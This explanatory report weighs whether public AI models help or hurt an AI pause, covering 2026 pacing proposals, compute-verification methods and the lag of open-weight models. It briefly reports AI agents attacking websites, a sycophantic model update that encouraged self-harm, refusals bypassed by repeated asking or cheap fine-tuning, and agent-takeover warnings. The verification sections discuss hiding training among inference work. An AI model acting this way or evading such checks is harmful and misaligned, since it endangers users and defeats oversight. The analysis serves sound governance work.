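# Do Widely Available AI Models Strengthen or Undermine an AI Pause?

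## What would an AI pause stop, and what would stay in public use?

An AI pause is an enforced halt to training or research that would make the most capable AI models more capable. The idea gained wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would have stayed on sale. Most later proposals would also restrict the development of stronger models while letting people keep using existing ones, as more than a billion people now do.

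Users, the companies that serve them and the data centres that run the models would therefore all remain active during a pause, and their activity could help to sustain or undermine it. Something similar happened on a small scale at the end of November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the current models remained as available as before.

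### What the terms mean

Training creates or improves a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Pretraining, the step that Anthropic postponed, is the first stage of training. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, as when Claude drafts a letter for a customer.

A pause that stops training but permits inference (running a trained model) would leave a great deal of hardware in use. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on much the same chips, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Inference takes roughly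 2 × N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹¹ for this model, so a single answer requires very little computation. But if a billion people each generated 10,000 tokens a day, they would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP daily and match the whole training run in three days.

Pacing slows improvement in frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models) without stopping it. Anthropic's delay is an example of pacing. In September, two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, unveiled a bill that would impose a pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and model reviews in place.

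Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying, for instance by sending inspectors to find out what a data centre is running. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing violations. Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what they call the "corporate death penalty". An agreement can have verification without enforcement, since an inspector may find an illegal training run but have no power to end it.

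Diffusion is the spread of capability from leading developers to others through released models, published methods, copying, staff who change jobs, or theft. For example, a small firm benefits from diffusion when it downloads a larger firm's model and builds its own system on it.

### Four levels of access

Access to a model comes in degrees, and the degree decides who could still act on the model once a pause had begun.

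| Level of access | Who can see it | Who can copy it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff only | Staff, with a smaller group able to read the weights | Staff who can reach the weights, or a thief | The company | The company |
| Selected partners | Partners see its answers; the weights usually stay with the company | The company; partners can collect answers | The company | The company, partner by partner |
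| Hosted public access | Anyone with an account sees its answers; the company can also see the requests | The company; any user can collect answers | The company, which may let customers adjust a version on its servers | The company, for everyone at once |
| Open weights | Anyone can run it and examine the weights | Anyone | Anyone, which includes stripping out safeguards | Nobody |

Public AI includes both of the lower rows, which differ in how easily a government could withdraw them. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so a government could order the provider to switch it off, and the provider could comply the same day. A government can forbid the next release of an open-weight model, but copies of the last one are on machines all over the world.

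Keeping a model's weights private does not fully prevent copying. Users of a hosted model cannot take its weights, but a developer can use its answers to train another model with some of the same abilities, a technique known as distillation. A model available only to a company's staff can still be stolen if the company's security is weak. Rojas reported that Anthropic gave stronger protection of its weights as one reason for the delay.

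Anyone who broke a pause would most likely do it with a model available only to staff, while the public might be studying one that is months older. The difference in capability between a company's internal and public models, called the internal–public gap, limits what outsiders can infer from the products they use.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No general pause is in force, either in the United States or between countries. There is only a voluntary accord, some decisions by individual companies, and a number of proposals. Most of the proposals were made between 12 September and 30 November.

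AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. OpenAI halted development of its models in July after the attack became public, and that month more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew on the incident in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third,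 democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

None of this was a pause, and Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He explained that he had thought little of the idea in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so there was little to learn from them in the time gained. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

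Three AI company leaders quickly endorsed the essay's direction, though none committed to a speed, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX replied an hour after the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by seven in the evening. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to start without waiting for government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom but asked why the company then winning the race should police itself. Altman said publicly that OpenAI would also take in evaluators and needed no new law to begin, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

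On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar released a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It is the closest current proposal to a national pause, though Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The bill defines as superintelligent any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could plausibly read that definition as covering some of the models that people already use every day.

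*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported OpenAI's second halt in three months. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Newspapers called this a pause, but nobody enforced it, and OpenAI alone would decide when it ended. The same article reported that President Trump agreed that week with China's president Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, and then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

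On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Two further proposals appeared on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, Anthropic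 will try a 14-day wait on research that expands capabilities and wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026).

The accompanying six-week delay applies only to pretraining, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Amodei defended the delay as substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported. Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of a lead that size. But the same article cited an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

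Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own plan the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and ask for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Altman and Brockman name no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty.

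Rules of this kind make it hard to separate pacing from pausing. Amodei, too, would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such a rule delays developers by some months if they can meet its condition. If nobody can, enforcing it creates a pause with no end date, even if it is called pacing.

### Two hypotheses about public use

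The scrutiny hypothesis holds that public AI strengthens a pause because millions of people use the models daily, and independent researchers can test them and compare the results with what companies have declared. On this view, somebody would notice if a hosted model suddenly became much better when its maker had supposedly stopped development. In September, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into a Department of Education website, though Condon noted that OpenAI had not confirmed this. The case suggests that outsiders can sometimes detect what companies have not confirmed, but these agents were operating on the open internet, and a forbidden training run inside a data centre leaves no such trail.

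The scrutiny hypothesis also has a political part. People who have watched a model do part of their job have a reason to care what the next one will do, and a lasting pause needs voters who care. Berkowitz described lawmakers rushing to act on AI in September, about seven weeks before an election, but attributed this to unpopular data centres and fear of catastrophe. People can have either concern without having used a chatbot. Another argument for keeping current models available is that safety researchers are meant to study them during the pause. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. This argument supports access for researchers more directly than access for everybody.

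According to the leakage hypothesis, publicly available AI undermines a pause. Developers who never agreed to stop can gain capability through open weights and distillation. Data centres that serve the public make secret training easier to hide, because both use the same chips and buildings and, as the arithmetic above suggests, the volume of legitimate work is enormous. Sales also keep companies well funded, staffed and eager to resume development, while customers who depend on their products want better ones.

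*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, an early study from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is relevant to the claim that AI capabilities leak. Over six months, the institute held closed working groups with developers and researchers, surveyed laboratories and academics, and compared categories of risk across levels of access to AI models. The study concluded that malicious use, compliance failures and unforeseen capabilities all become more likely as access widens, and that developers racing each other are more likely to cut corners at the most open levels. These conclusions are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they concern harm in general, not how open access would affect an agreement to pause.

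The evidence on commercial pressure is mixed. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before announcing its delay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that a company racing to superintelligence in order to set an example draws others into both races. Yet Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading has many causes, and investors may have liked that the products stayed on sale, so the rise is weak evidence that they would tolerate a halt of several years.

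The hypotheses are compatible. Users might catch some violations while distillation helps a rival catch up. Whether public access then helps or hurts, compared with a pause that also closed it, depends on which effect is larger. Public access to open-weight models that have already been released can no longer be closed, so a pause could only govern new releases. Each new open-weight release gives outside researchers the fullest view of a model, but it also gives every developer the model itself. Hosted access shows researchers less and lets rivals copy capabilities more slowly, and the provider can restrict it later. If only staff have access, the public can neither learn anything from the model nor pass anything on, so verification would depend on insiders and inspectors.

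The balance also depends on which countries the pause covers. If only the United States paused, foreign developers could lawfully continue training and use whatever American companies still offered. Amodei, as quoted by Berkowitz, says democracies can pace AI development only within the lead that American companies hold over Chinese ones. Beyond that, projects that aren't paced pull ahead. If public models speed up those projects, they shorten the time available for a pause.

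An international pause would bind the main rivals, but it is much harder to get. In Amodei's ranking of possible agreements, reported by ABC News, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible, joint testing before release is harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI is harder still. A full halt would require more than any of these. If governments did agree to one, leaked capability would mostly help countries that had not signed and covert projects (secret development that breaks the pause). A covert project that starts from a strong public model has less left to develop. This shortens the response window, which is the time other countries have to act after the secret work begins and before its advance becomes decisive.

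## Can a pause be verified while data centres keep serving the public?

A covert project needs chips, so plans for verifying a pause begin with finding them. One of the most detailed draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the training of stronger models while data centres keep running existing ones.

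The draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

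These limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues counted as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They set the limits lower because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of training can achieve.

The draft would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) to keep it at a declared site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. But it would cover a small company that offers an open-weight model to the public from three eight-chip servers in one building. Such a company might have to move its chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

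### Finding the chips and following new ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: finding existing chips, making sure new ones go to monitored sites, and making sure nobody at those sites breaks the rules.

New chips are comparatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the fast memory they use. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared site. MIRI's draft would halt production at any factory where inspectors could not do this.

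Existing chips are harder to account for. Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters and move them into declared sites, and other countries would want to check the list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 15% of them in particular buildings, though it looked only for large facilities. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because sites that large need distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations come to need less computing, the search for hidden chips will be the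 first part of verification to fail.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

Serving the public does little to complicate these steps. A company that sells access to a model has customers and electricity bills, and it gains nothing by hiding the data centre it uses to serve those customers. Inspectors would instead struggle to find chips that don't serve anyone.

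### Telling training from serving

If a pause shut down every AI chip, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as reliable even where all other monitoring leaves doubt. If some chips stay on to serve the public, inspectors have to establish what those chips are computing. The same chips can do both training and inference, so a country that claims to be doing only inference needs a way to prove it, as MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research points out.

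The difference between conventional training and inference is fairly clear. In both, chips run text through the model. In training, they then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. These two extra stages leave traces in the electricity that a chip uses and in the data that it exchanges with other chips.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, is harder to recognise because much of the work is done with the same software that they use to serve customers. In each round, the model uses this software to attempt a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely in the next round. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026)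 collects measurements in which generating the attempts took between roughly 70% and more than 90% of each round's time. The paper's own smaller tests gave 49%, or 58% when the answers were longer.

These are shares of time rather than of arithmetic, and they vary with the task. Even so, an inspector who checked such a run at random moments would often find a model answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the answers go to a scoring program, and the machines receive new weights after each update. A public service, by contrast, sends its answers to customers and can run the same weights for months. Inspectors would therefore want to know whether the weights had changed and where the answers went, and they cannot learn either just by seeing that a chip is busy.

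Some inference could break a pause even if no weights changed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that if a model can do banned research, inspectors have to make sure nobody is using it for that. Scher and colleagues thought this much harder than checking for training. In August 2025 they could largely set the problem aside, because existing models did not seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence by much. A year later, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which suggests that inspectors can no longer set the problem aside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators may become unable to rely on the distinction between training and inference as models gain more ability from extra computation during use.

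### How small a diversion would matter

How closely inspectors must look depends on how much computation a violation takes. Suppose each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the top speed of an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, and a training run achieves 40% of this, or 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip. With 16 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2.5 years. The table gives the time for other cases, including the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

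| Chips | 10²³ FLOP (MIRI's limit for post-training) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit for new training) | 10²⁷ FLOP (limit in two other proposals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 months | 2.5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 35 hours | 2 weeks | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

The first row shows why MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 chips alone. Scher and colleagues assume slightly better utilisation and calculate that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which they consider somewhat impractical for a violator. But the same cluster could reach the post-training limit in a few months, and they accept that the permitted size may have to fall to eight chips.

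A company that serves the public with 100,000 chips could divert 1% of them and complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, and its customers would probably notice nothing. The whole fleet could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so the run would use only 0.04% of its annual capacity. Demand for a chatbot surely varies by more than that from one day to the next.

Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 1% of the fleet would need 40 years. To finish within a year, the company would have to divert about 40% of its chips, which it could hardly do without customers or inspectors noticing. So whether a pause can be verified while data centres serve the public depends heavily on where governments set the limit. A high limit is far easier to check, but it permits training runs a thousand times larger than a low limit would, and those runs would produce better models each year as methods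 improved. A low limit gives more protection in theory, but inspectors would have to account for almost everything that a public-serving fleet does.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use technology (security features in chips, taps on network cables, and sensors for things like power use), and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The checks are meant to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the rate assumed above, eight times MIRI's limit, so a system that met this aim could still miss the smallest violations MIRI wants to stop.

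### Re-running a sample of the work

One check suits public services well. The operator records every job, including the model, the request and the answer, and inspectors later repeat a random sample to see whether they get the same result. To prevent the operator from rewriting its records, a device computes a short code, called a hash, from each one as the work happens. Altering a record would completely change its hash, but nobody can read the record's contents from the hash.

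*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a system that would do this for a whole data centre. Taps on every cable to the outside world would hash the traffic in both directions. The inspecting country would receive only the hashes, and the operator could confirm that nothing else had left with them. Inspectors could then pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

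A few thousand random checks can detect even a small share of false records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total, however large the total is. By the same formula, a 95% chance of detection takes about 300 checks if 1% of records are false, and about 7,500 if 0.04% are. Repeating an answer given to the public also takes little computation. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights used earlier, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a quarter of a second on one chip at the speed assumed here. One chip could repeat 7,500 such answers in about half an hour, or somewhat longer in practice, since chips often run less efficiently when they generate text.

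But sampling only catches false records. A chip that does unrecorded work leaves nothing to sample, so inspectors also need to account for each chip's time. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation after inspectors subtract the verified work. In the 100,000-chip example, the unverified chip-hours would have to stay below 0.04% of a year's capacity to rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Rough accounting would be enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but the precision needed for 10²⁴ FLOP seems a long way off, since Baker and colleagues still list estimating how efficiently a given job should run as an open research problem.

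Repeating a job exactly is also hard, because chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers checking an AI provider's work, therefore requires the data hashes to match exactly but allows a small tolerance in the numerical results.

The taps make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of a data centre unnoticed, but they do not prevent the work. They also depend on physical monitoring of the building, since a cable that nobody knew about would have no tap. And somebody has to build a facility that can repeat the data centre's work and that both countries trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

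This work is at an early stage. In August, Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, described the field as a small group of engineers. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in some months. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures too. A rack is much smaller than a fleet of 100,000 chips, but these tests should show whether the basic method works against a determined opponent.

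### Measuring power, and limiting what the chips can do

Inspectors could also identify the kind of work a chip is doing by measuring the current in its power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The method requires inspectors' equipment at the site, and nobody yet knows how well it works on other chips.

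*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The approach works only if the operator cannot tamper with the readings.

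Even a test with 98% accuracy produces many false alarms when almost every chip is doing permitted work. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the software misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips were secretly training, one round of readings would flag nearly all of them, along with about 3,000 chips doing permitted work. Repeated readings would clear some of these, though probably not chips whose permitted work resembles training. Reinforcement learning is also a difficulty because it involves long stretches of text generation between weight updates. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three forms of fine-tuning, and every training trace they recorded included an update. Power measurement is therefore better for deciding where to inspect than for ruling out secret training across a whole fleet.

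A different approach is to make training impractical on the chips that serve the public. Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas users' questions and the model's answers contain little. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips quickly within groups of, say, 128 and very slowly between groups. This would require monitoring at the site but only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard.

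Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference. MIRI thinks these would be inefficient at pretraining but that a determined government might manage to use them for it anyway, so a pause would need chips designed to make training impossible. Such chips could not update a model's weights, but they could still generate the attempts that reinforcement learning uses, so inspectors would still have to track the chips' outputs.

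### Inspectors inside the companies

Baker and colleagues judge that an operator could probably evade the technical methods until research on them advances a good deal, but that methods relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring built into chips to take another two to five years, so their draft starts with inspectors who have continuous access to the chips. They point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

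*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a commentary that AI Frontiers published in August 2026, proposes sending inspectors into AI companies as well as data centres. Under this plan, called Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at the leading AI developers. They would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could question employees and examine the machines. AI agents could help them search the records. Companies already keep most of these logs for their own purposes, so the commentary argues that a slowdown needs political will rather than new technology.

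This kind of access lets inspectors see the purpose of a job, which hardware measurements don't reveal. A chip generating thousands of answers looks much the same whether they are for customers or for a training program, but the instruction that started the job, the code behind it and the messages about it would differ. Inspectors could also see whether staff were using an existing model for banned research, which a power meter can't detect.

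The plan also has weaknesses. Nobody has tried it with AI companies, and inspectors would depend on records kept by the people they were inspecting. The commentary compares the task to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads by hand, but a log file is easier to falsify than a warhead. It also suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computing. That should catch a very large training run, though one of 10²⁴ FLOP might not stand out at a company with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would also have to cover hosting companies as well as well-known labs, because many firms serve models they did not develop. Even so, this is the only method governments could start using within months to distinguish a public service from a training run.

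### What users and companies would give up

Checking what a public service computes means handling what people have typed into it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the inspecting country sees only hashes, but the operator has to keep the underlying data, including users' questions and the model's answers, for as long as the agreement requires. The company might therefore have to keep a copy of a conversation that a user had deleted.

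The usual reply to privacy concerns is that a few thousand checks would sample only a tiny share of a large service's traffic, and that a secure facility could examine those samples without showing inspectors the text. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to reveal only what inspectors need, and they list user data among the things to protect. Baker and colleagues would exempt smaller computing projects, and they warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. These safeguards limit what inspectors see, but they do less to protect the stored conversations, which hackers or a domestic government might want for other reasons.

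Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for Whole-Lab Inspection, which would let a rival country's inspectors read a company's code. AI Frontiers' commentary argues that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research, and a capable state can bribe insiders or break into networks. This argument has some merit, but theft is slow, risky and partial, while inspectors would have full access every day. The loss would matter less if the pause held, because the rival could not lawfully use what it learned to train a stronger model, but if the pause collapsed, both sides would resume competing with knowledge of each other's best ideas.

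Amodo favours revealing much less. Governments would agree on a few narrow claims, for example that certain chips are doing only inference or running one approved model, and companies would prove those claims without showing their weights or customer data. This would be easier for companies and users to accept, but it depends on the technology still in pilots.

MIRI's draft would also require chips to be switched off if no available method let inspectors rule out prohibited use, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. The public would lose the service those chips had provided. A government that wanted to start a pause soon, keep its chatbots running and keep foreign inspectors out of its companies would probably have to accept a training limit well above 10²⁴ FLOP.

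## How do public models pass capability to developers outside a pause?

Companies in countries that never signed a pause, and covert projects in countries that did, can both use public AI models. They can download an open-weight model and build on it, train their own model on a hosted model's answers, or use either kind as a research assistant.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of a download depends on how good the best open-weight model is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The estimate is based on the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach that score,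 about three months earlier.

When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days, and it grew by a day every day after that because nobody published anything better. Two people using the same method can therefore get different answers if they measure on different days between releases. The lag also depends on the country. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so a pause that bound only American companies would not restrict the better source of open weights.

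Other studies use different tests to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI averages the lag over 2026 on its own index of general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which favours open models, compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can finish. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, eight of which keep their questions private.

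| Source | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

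Some of the disagreement comes from using different dates. AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Barry counts back from October, when the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had already been available for some weeks.

The choice of skill probably matters more. Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, was 95 days behind overall when its weights came out in July. That month, the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. A developer who downloaded Kimi K3 in July would have got a model close to the frontier for general work but much weaker at this task.

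A lag measured in months can also understate the difference in ability if the frontier has just jumped. AISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June, 70 short hacking tasks and found it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. CAISI nevertheless judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest American ones. The findings are consistent because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out in April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen.

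Moonshot tried to limit what its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, would pass on by removing hacking material from its training data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model still performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The institute concluded that downloadable models had become more capable, while their lag in hacking had stayed broadly the same since July.

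The longest lag in the table comes from tests whose questions are private. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. If makers of open-weight models do this more than their closed rivals, public tests will overstate how well their models handle unfamiliar work. AI research is mostly unfamiliar work, so an outside developer may get less from downloading one of these models than the general indexes suggest.

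In Mozilla's analysis of METR's data, the length of task that closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long as open models can. For a pause, three to seven months is a reasonable working range for the lag, though it is likely longer in some specialised skills. This range covers only publicly available models, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

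### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later in 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it has no reliable way to prevent people from using or sharing existing copies.

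OpenAI also could not attach lasting conditions to those copies. A company that hosts a model can filter its use, watch for misuse and close accounts. But anyone who runs the model on their own machines can delete the filters, and a little further training removes the model's tendency to refuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without retraining it, by asking again a few times. A licence or built-in refusal meant to prevent a model's use for AI development would probably fail in the same way.

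Users can also undermine the safeguards of hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents, through the provider's customisation service. But the provider can close that service or withdraw the altered version.

The models already in circulation are large by the standards of the strictest proposals. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴, four to five times the limit above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training. The draft would stop people from training equivalent models from scratch, but it would not make the existing ones illegal, and anybody could still download them.

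A public model such as gpt-oss-120b gives a covert project a considerable head start. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would need about 12 years to perform the estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train it. With the same chips, the project can instead download the model in an afternoon and use all its computing to improve it.

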